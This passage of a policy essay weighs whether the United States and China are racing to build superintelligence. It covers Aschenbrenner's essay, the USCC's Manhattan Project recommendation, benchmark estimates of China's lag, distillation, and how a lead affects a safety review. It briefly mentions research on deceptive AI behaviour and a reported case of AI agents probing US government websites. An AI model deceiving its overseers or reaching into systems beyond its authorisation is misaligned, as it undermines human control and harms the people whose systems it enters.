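He began from the claim that superintelligence was near. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, he expected AGI as soon as 2027. He thought that because AGI could do AI research, it would quickly design better versions of itself, and superintelligence would soon follow. This looks less far-fetched than it did in 2024. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, wrote in 2026 that the early stages of this process are arguably visible already, because AI agents do so much of the programming in AI development.

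Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would decide who held military power. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay, uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example. An American-led coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated an Iraqi army of similar size in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He wrote that with billions of automated scientists working on weapons, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, and a few months might be enough if progress was fast enough. He thought the leader might even be able to find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they could be used.

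Not everyone accepts this. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent attacker. Others expect espionage to erase any lead. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because he believed that China could easily steal American AI secrets.

He conceded that Chinese models at best matched those of second-tier American companies, and that China had produced none of the key breakthroughs of recent years. But he thought it could catch up by building more computing capacity and stealing American technology. By his estimate, Huawei's AI chip cost only two or three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He expected electricity to limit the largest computing centres more than chips would, and in ten years China had added about as much generating capacity as the United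 States had in total. He also thought Chinese spies could steal American companies' methods or copy a finished model.

Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should assume it would face an all-out Chinese effort, but he did not claim that China was already racing. He wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI".

He concluded that the state must step in. In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence." He also thought the country might need a six-month delay at a critical stage to make sure its systems were safe, which a two-month lead would not allow.

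These premises support tighter security better than they support a state takeover. If Chinese spies might steal a model, it makes sense to guard it well whether or not China is racing, and a government can impose strict security on private companies. A state-run sprint depends much more on the assumption that China is racing, because if it isn't, the country will have run the risks of haste for nothing. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach points out that the proposal also depends on AI remaining controllable, and thinks research on deceptive behaviour by AI systems has weakened the case for expecting this.

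### What the commission asked for

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the USCC made a similar proposal. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, submitted on 19 November, recommended that Congress set up and pay for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners approved the report, and they listed this proposal first among the ten most important of their 32 recommendations.

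They wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that lets the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other orders.

The recommendation included no budget and no measures to make the resulting AI safe. It is also unclear what would have counted as reaching the project's goal, because the commissioners defined AGI in the same sentence both as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

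Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as it had for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme. Private contractors built much of the Manhattan Project, but General Groves gave them a single goal and timetable. Kuiken left such arrangements to the executive branch. Without them, several AI companies could hold government contracts and keep competing with one another. That would not be a single national project, and it would add a race against China to the commercial race instead of replacing it.

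The commissioners had a good deal of evidence about Chinese AI, mostly from public sources.

| Subject | What the commissioners reported in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips |
| Chips for training AI | Huawei claimed up to 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, but many of its chips came out faulty |
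| State support for chips | Over $150 billion since 2014, and a further fund of $47.5 billion announced in May 2024 |
| Cloud computing | Three American companies had 67% of the world market, and China's three largest had about 8% |
| AI models | Industry insiders put Chinese companies at least a year behind, and the chairman of Alibaba said at least two |
| Recent progress | By June 2024, some analysts thought two Chinese models had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures |

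On this evidence, the United States was ahead in most of what advanced AI requires. The USCC also thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips with current technology, and noted that censorship might hold Chinese models back. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a Chinese company had to test it on at least 20,000 questions and submit a list of at least 5,000 questions that the chatbot would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

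The case for a crash programme therefore had to rest on where China was heading. The commissioners showed that China's leaders were ambitious and spending heavily. But a government can want to lead the world in AI for many reasons, such as improving its factories, weapons or surveillance, without trying to build AGI.

### The dispute over the evidence

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, was more definite. He told Reuters on the day of publication that "China is racing towards AGI" (story reproduced by the think tank CNAS, 2024). Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts.

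The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's report for evidence for this claim. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day in his newsletter, Obsolete, he wrote that the report's 793 pages contain only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment. Lovely did not claim to know that China wasn't racing, but he asked why the commissioners had left out solid evidence if there was any.

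The commissioners might have had secret evidence, because they received classified briefings and could put what they learned into a classified annex. But their examples of briefing topics, such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and overhead Chinese surveillance, do not include AI. When Kuiken defended the recommendation in February 2025, he cited no secret intelligence. He told Axios that Americans should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and should not rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them one day that China was further ahead than they had thought. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, said he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

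Kuiken's point about the agencies has some support, because the CIA did not expect the first Soviet atomic bomb so soon. But American physicists had made the same kind of assumption about Germany, and a lack of news could not correct it. If the absence of any sign of a Chinese AGI project means only that the surprise has not come yet, the United States should always be racing, whether or not there is evidence of a rival project.

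Kuiken also gave little weight to the dangers of haste. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, he said there were definitely risks that the country would have to confront, but he would rather the American government had the technology than China's. That is a reason to care who gets AGI first, but it does not show that hurrying is worth the added risk, particularly for a country that is already ahead.

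Some of Lovely's other criticisms are weaker. He listed technical errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and to OpenAI as a model rather than a company. These errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI had checked the draft, but the commissioners could still have been right about China. He also argued that China's 2017 plan set targets consistent with ordinary industrial growth, including an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. That plan was public and already seven years old in 2024, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted then.

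Lovely compared the recommendation to the missile gap, but the comparison fits only partly. In the late 1950s Americans believed that the Soviets were ahead or soon would be, whereas the commissioners reported in 2024 that their own country was leading. In both cases, though, people were alarmed by a forecast of what the rival would do that went beyond what anyone could observe.

In a comment that Lovely added to his article, the writer Gwern asked what the United States would do if it won. If it reached AGI a year before China, Gwern argued, Chinese leaders would know that AGI was possible and would start racing in earnest. The United States would then have a year to decide whether to sabotage their project, attack it, buy them off or do nothing. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made the related argument in 2024 that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose.

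Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use its lead to impose safety rules on other countries, much as it had once offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for limits on nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb about four years after Hiroshima, long before those limits existed, so the precedent is not very encouraging about whether this approach would work on the main rival.

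### What the government did

The United States does not have an AI Manhattan Project as of December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still compete to build the most capable American systems, and no government agency directs their work towards AGI. In July 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* discussed a government takeover of AGI development, which is still hypothetical. A secret project on that scale is unlikely, because it would need so many of the chips and researchers that the companies are competing for.

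The government has, however, used competition with China to justify several smaller measures. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump revoked a Biden executive order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 proved Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had hobbled American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same.

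In this case, officials did remove a specific safety requirement and gave a rival's progress as a reason. But Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal the order, so R1 cannot have caused the decision. Sacks cited R1 afterwards to defend the repeal.

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It proposed removing regulations, discouraging states from passing their own AI laws, speeding up the construction of data centres and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. It also recommended research on making AI systems more reliable and easier to understand. It did not propose a crash programme to build AGI, which some of Trump's advisers did not believe was close. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". Sacks took winning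 to mean that the rest of the world would use American technology.

The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) also describes a contest over the use of AI. It argues that China's freely available models and its manufacturing strength reinforce each other, because cheap AI can spread quickly through factories, logistics and robotics. A government worried mainly about this contest would have little reason to start a Manhattan Project for AGI.

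The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, sounds the most like a Manhattan Project for AGI. The order describes a race for technological dominance and compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is much narrower than AGI: the Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training AI models that speed up research in areas such as energy and materials. Private companies can take part, but they remain independent and still develop their own models.

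Rendall and colleagues record that in September 2026 Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China. Later that month he and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Trump asked for these modest commitments despite his talk of winning.

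According to Reuters, Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails on AI, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Under that condition, American safety policy would depend partly on how far ahead of China officials believed they were, with a larger lead allowing more caution.

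## How close is China, and is it racing?

Most public measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models two to eight months behind the best American ones, at least among models that outsiders can test. There is less evidence about the Chinese government's aims. Most of it suggests that Beijing is trying to spread AI through the economy rather than racing to build superintelligence, though several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI.

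### Measuring the gap

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

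CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different questions. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated both from the models' results and put ability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

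DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months, because DeepSeek had chosen different benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 were almost level in mathematics, but on a programming test that CAISI had never published, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 44%. Developers can prepare a model for well-known tests, deliberately or not, so unpublished ones are better evidence. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

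Still, CAISI has a reason to make American models look good, because NIST, its parent agency, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. During the missile gap, the Air Force had the opposite incentive, to make its rival look strong, because that helped its budget. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI found a widening American lead, while independent measurements showed a roughly constant one.

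Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In the first months of 2026, it compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were four months behind on average, or 8 points on the index. But Epoch AI also found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. Both estimates are reasonable because, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scores rise in jumps when companies release models, so the gap in months depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it or a smooth trend.

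Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 9% for May and 6% for June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported around 3%. A percentage gap in scores doesn't convert to a fixed number of months. The average gap can also look small mainly because it includes tests on which every leading model scores close to the maximum. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% in one mathematics competition, but in abstract reasoning DeepSeek V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

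| Measurement | Period | How far behind China was |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best public models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, open-weight against closed models | early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results for the same model | April 2026 | about 2 months |
| Stanford AI Index, top models | published April 2026 | 2.7% |
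| Bloomberg Intelligence, top models | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily, top models | October 2026 | about 3% |

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and many Americans concluded that the US had lost its lead in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world. In one widely used ranking it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less.

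A week later, British and American government testers published a less flattering assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 tests using real flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. By September, after new American releases, Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

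The forecasts changed again in November, after a new US rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes unnamed people who said that the Chinese company Z.AI was late with its next flagship model, and that Moonshot expected to take a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. An official who followed the headlines would have believed in May that the United States was eight months ahead, in July that its lead had vanished, and in November that it was about to grow.

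### Why the answers differ

All these measurements compare models that companies have released. In a race to superintelligence, the best model inside each company matters more, especially if it helps to build the next one. The leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. Nobody outside Moonshot and DeepSeek knows what those companies are holding back, but Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3 in full within eleven days of its launch. The American lead may well be longer than these measurements suggest.

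The American lead may be shorter for some purposes. The government testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Customers get versions that refuse many requests for help with hacking, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore find the Chinese model more useful than one would expect from its scores.

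Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into industry, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. Anthropic alleges distillation on a much larger scale. It accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

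A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation on this scale the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying better engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. That would make sense if American models usually refuse to demonstrate hacking to unknown users.

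How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on who is right in this disagreement. A company that trains on a rival's answers can stay close behind, but it depends on the rival's progress. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If Chinese progress comes mostly from distillation, American haste speeds up both countries, and an American pause would also slow China down. The United States would lose its lead much faster during a pause if that progress comes mostly from Chinese engineering.

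Chips are the other main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but the difference is probably large. Yet the two models were only 5 points apart on Epoch AI's index, or about four months at the recent pace of progress. Chinese companies have evidently found ways to build strong models with less computation, whether by copying or by their own ingenuity, but they would still like more chips. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, one speaker quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

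### What Beijing seems to want

China's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It concentrates on getting industries to use AI, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but promises only that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. This commits the government to some research, but not to a method or a deadline. The Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic than the English one, because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

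In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke made the fullest case that China is not racing. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that there was no sign of heavy investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. They also pointed to an April 2025 law that gave private companies stronger legal protection, which Beijing would be unlikely to pass if it were preparing to take over its AI industry.

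The government's actions fit this account. It has made no concerted effort to centralize the country's AI computing power, which a state project would need to do if it followed the American method of training ever larger models. It also lets Chinese companies publish their best models. A government that expected the first superintelligence to determine who ruled the world would probably want to keep such models from its rivals. Rendall and colleagues likewise see none of the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But publishing models also helps a company that is behind win users, so Beijing might stop allowing it if Chinese companies took the lead.

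Some evidence suggests that China is racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. China's leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, though they have also stressed the need to control the risks. The state also spends heavily on chips, but chips have many uses besides AGI.

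*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) argues that AI is "first-past-the-post" for these two countries, because better models, more computing power and more talent will help decide which of them dominates. Chinese leaders who agreed would have a strong motive to sprint, but the Chinese documents suggest a different view of the stakes.

A secret project is harder to rule out, partly because it might not look like the one Americans expect. Some prominent Chinese scientists, such as Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, think that true AGI will have to act in the physical world. A state project based on that view might consist of robotics laboratories and need no enormous data centre. States can also hide large projects for years, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. A project using the American method would be harder to hide,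 because it would need a large share of China's scarce advanced chips, and the companies that lost them would fall visibly behind.

On balance, some Chinese companies want AGI, while the government mostly wants AI to help the economy, and there is no good evidence that it has adopted the companies' goal. However, much of this evidence dates from before Kimi K3 and the American advances of late 2026, and Chinese leaders could change their minds well before they could write a new Five-Year Plan.

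### How the race looks from China

Chinese officials have their own fears about American AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system. He named Claude and GPT among the models that could make it easier to find weaknesses in software and turn them into weapons. A security minister has professional reasons to sound alarmed, but judging by British and American test results, he was right that American models are very good at this.

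American statements can also weaken the people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the US government published its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but talk of a race could plausibly reduce safety on the other side in this way.

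The two governments also interpret the same actions differently. In July 2026, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American technology controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues think that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the American narrative takes hold that the two countries are already racing to the same goal.

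### Who promoted the race narrative

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim traced the history of this claim in *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper. They found that technology companies and investors had used competition with China to argue for many policies, some of which contradict one another. Liu summarised much of the paper for Transformer, which Hashim edits.

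| Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (then Facebook), 2018 | Chinese companies would get ahead under looser rules | freedom to develop technology such as facial recognition |
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI | more military spending on AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | China could overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first | tighter controls on chip exports |
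| A campaign funded by Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | a Californian bill would let China take the lead | no compulsory safety testing |
| OpenAI, 2025 | American AI had to prevail over Chinese authoritarian AI | faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules |
| Nvidia | the United States wins by sharing its technology with the world | weaker controls on chip exports |

OpenAI's comments on the government's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, and in connection with every proposal. Several of the companies making such arguments stood to gain directly. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Officials also promoted the idea of a race. Some of President Biden's senior advisers came to believe that AGI was near and that whichever country built it first would gain a lasting advantage. President Trump's advisers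 kept talking about a race, though with a different goal.

Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes elsewhere that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." This is a well-supported account of who has been telling the story in public, but it doesn't settle whether the story is true, because people with something to gain are sometimes right. The US Army and Navy had budgetary reasons to give low estimates of Soviet missiles, but their estimates were the most accurate. Anthropic had a commercial reason to accuse Chinese companies of copying its models, but Reuters' documents show that distillation is widespread in China, and Chinese officials defended the practice.

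The race narrative combines three claims. Chinese companies are certainly trying to catch up with American ones, and they have come close. It is much less certain that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, or that the first country to build it would permanently dominate the other. Advocates often use evidence for the first claim to support the other two.

The critics' evidence is also less independent than it looks. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the study and the main article arguing that China is not racing, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work. Liu also discloses that *Transformer*'s main funder gave money to two of the research centres that helped shape Biden's policy. The critics may still be right, but it would help to have both sides' claims checked by someone who can read Chinese policy documents and has no position in the American debate.

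### What an outsider can see

In some ways, foreign analysts know more about Chinese AI than the Americans knew about Soviet missiles before satellites could photograph the launch sites. They can download and test Chinese models, which the CIA could not do with Soviet missiles. They can also read the developers' papers, patents and job advertisements, which is how Reuters traced the spread of distillation.

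AI progress is much harder to measure than missile numbers, however. An analyst who found a missile launcher in a photograph could add one to the total, and other analysts would usually agree. A photograph of a data centre shows roughly how much computing it could do, but not which models it trains or for whom. Chinese companies may also use data centres outside China. The New York Times reported that another company had operated Nvidia chips in Malaysia on Alibaba's behalf. Photographs also can't reveal a better training method or the theft of a model, which a thief can copy without removing the original.

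Estimates of AI progress also go out of date much faster than counts of missile silos did. Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth in about two months, so a careful report on its rank could have been wrong by the time an official read it.

It is even harder to prove that something does not exist. Satellites eventually made it possible to rule out hidden Soviet missiles, but no similar search could show that a Chinese company has no secret model far better than its public ones. Chinese analysts have the same problem with American companies, and theirs is probably worse because those companies publish fewer of their models and keep the strongest to themselves.

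## Would a single national AI project still be hurried by a foreign rival?

A foreign rival would probably still hurry a single national AI project. Merging the American AI companies would end the competition between them, but the project's managers would still have to decide how fast to go, and they would base that decision partly on how close they thought China was. It is much less clear whether they would hurry more or less than the companies do now.

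No country has merged its AI companies, so there is no direct test. Weapons projects show that haste does not require a commercial competitor. The Manhattan Project kept up its pace after the Alsos mission found that Germany had no bomb, and the managers of Mayak and the R-16 missile took deadly risks. The remaining evidence comes from reasoning about incentives and from what AI companies and the US government did in 2026.

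### Which pressures would end?

An AI company that holds back its best model can lose customers to a competitor and disappoint its investors. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He presumably thought the pressure was strong enough to need resisting. A few days earlier he had said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and had hinted at a joint safety plan, according to Oreskovic's *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (2026).

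Most of this commercial pressure would disappear in a sole national project, but other pressures would stay or take a new form.

| Source of pressure | Competing companies | Sole national project |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | customers may leave for a better model | ends |
| Investors | want growth and a return | ends, but legislators want results for their money |
| Release dates | a competitor's launch can bring a date forward | ends, but elections and summits can set dates |
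| Estimate of the foreign lead or lag | one concern among several | probably the main reason to hurry |
| Founding mandate | usually to build a product or make money | possibly to beat China |
| Rivalry between teams | present inside each company | continues, over chips, staff and credit |

A national project's founding mandate could strongly affect whether fear of a rival hurries it. In 2024 the USCC recommended that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. If those words were in the project's founding law, its director would find it awkward to report that the race was not close.

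OpenAI also distinguishes commercial from national competition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, while countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. OpenAI has an obvious reason to praise competition, since a merger would absorb it. But the distinction is sound, and a merger would address only commercial competition.

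Competition can also make companies more careful. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the fullest analysis of the question, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson write that companies have reasons to look for flaws in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. If customers want safer products and can recognize them, companies also have a reason to build them. A merger would remove these incentives along with the harmful ones. Hadshar and Davidson add that regulation could reduce much of the harmful racing between companies without a merger, so they expect a merger to reduce domestic racing, but perhaps not by much.

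### Would the American lead grow?

Hadshar and Davidson think the size of the American lead matters most for the race with China. A country that is far ahead has room to slow down at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when they think safety work is especially valuable. A larger lead should therefore mean less racing. Oddly, going faster now could allow the country to go more slowly later.

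A merger might increase the American lead, because one project could use the computing power that several companies now divide. But China might respond by merging its own companies, and might do it more quickly and efficiently. The American project would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies it replaced, and it might innovate less because fewer independent groups would be trying out ideas. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where American companies get most of their advanced chips.

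The gain from merging could easily vanish, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and pooling its computing power would add four months to the lead. If bureaucracy shortens the lead by two months and China's response by three, the final lead is five months, one less than before the merger. If China cannot respond, the final lead is eight months.

A lead is worth little if the rival can steal the finished model. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's model would be harder to steal, because there would be fewer security systems that could fail and the government would probably help to protect it. They also think China would have more reason to try, and its spies might start earlier, before the project's defences were ready. They do not know which effect would be larger.

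A single national project might be harder to pause, even with a longer lead. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, anyone who proposed stopping for several months would seem to be giving up on the project's purpose. The Manhattan Project suggests that this difficulty could outlast the rivalry, because by 1945 its managers had found other reasons to hurry.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the net effect on racing with China is unclear. Their tentative guess is that racing "would probably intensify", because a merger would prompt China to speed up and to try harder to steal American models. They call their paper a rough research note and list ways in which they could be wrong. China might lack the computing power to respond, or the American merger might go surprisingly smoothly. (They also oppose a merger on balance, but mainly because it would concentrate so much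 power in a few hands. They put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, and accept that a higher figure could change their view.)

The guess looks somewhat stronger now than when it was published in December 2024. Since then, Chinese companies have used far less computing power to build models only months behind the best public American ones, so a shortage of chips might not stop China from responding. There is also no good evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence. If it isn't, it has a lot of room to speed up, and an American project whose declared aim was to beat China would give it a reason to.

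The first step of their argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that leaders who believe they are far ahead will use some of the lead for safety. On 26 September 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that President Trump had ruled out "putting on brakes" on the grounds that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown, so he saw no reason to use the lead for safety. A longer lead makes it easier to be cautious, but only leaders who believe in the danger will want to be.

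### A review that takes six months

Suppose the people running a national project take the danger seriously. They have a new model, and a proper safety review would take six months, during which they cannot use it to build the next one. They are in fact twelve months ahead of China. If they know this, they can do the review and still be six months ahead. If they believe they are only three months ahead, they will expect to finish three months behind, and will probably skip the review.

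The table also shows what happens if the lead really is three months. It assumes that China keeps going at the same speed throughout.

| True lead | Estimated lead | Decision | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | review | 6 months ahead with a reviewed model |
| 12 months | 3 months | no review | 12 months ahead with an unreviewed model |
| 3 months | 3 months | no review | 3 months ahead with an unreviewed model |
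| 3 months | 12 months | review | 3 months behind with a reviewed model |

Officials who estimate their country's lead over a foreign rival at three months will make the same decision whether or not they are correct. If the lead is actually longer, the country takes a risk with the model for no benefit. Officials whose estimate is correct face a real dilemma, which a better estimate would not resolve. Overestimating the lead is also harmful, because the country then loses a race it could have won.

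In practice officials would be unsure which figure was right. The payoffs from the earlier models (1 for a safe success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* for a rival's success) can show how much the uncertainty matters. Let *p* be the probability that the lead is only three months, and *d* the chance of a disaster if the officials skip the review. Assume that the review removes the danger and that the rival, if it wins, succeeds safely. Reviewing is then worth 1 − *pe* and skipping the review is worth 1 − *d*, so the officials should skip it only if

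*d* < *pe*.

If *e* is 0.5 and skipping the review carries a 20% risk of disaster, they should skip it only when *p* is above 40%. Suppose the analysts think there is a 30% chance that the lead is three months and a 70% chance that it is twelve. The review is then the better choice, at 0.85 against 0.80 for skipping it. But if a cautious official passes on only the three-month figure, and the director treats it as certain, *p* becomes 1 and the review appears to be worth 0.50. The project then wrongly skips the review, even though nobody has lied about the evidence.

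If the rival would skip its own review and run the same 20% risk, losing to it is worse, and the review comes out only slightly ahead of hurrying, at 0.82 against 0.80. Fear of a careless rival is therefore a stronger argument for hurrying than fear of a careful one.

These numbers are fairly close to the real ones. Public estimates of China's lag in 2026 mostly ran from two to eight months, so whether a six-month review would have fit within the lead depended on which estimate officials chose. Officials would also have faced the choice again during the review. If a project had begun one in May 2026, when the American government's testers had just put the lead at about eight months, it would have been less than halfway through when Kimi K3 came out and newspapers announced that the lead had gone.

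### Who could dispute the estimate?

Someone inside the project would have to argue that the three-month figure was wrong, and most of the people who might do so would be poorly placed to win the argument. The director's budget and powers would depend on the rival being close, so the director would have a reason to claim a lead big enough to suggest competence but not so big that the project could manage with less money.

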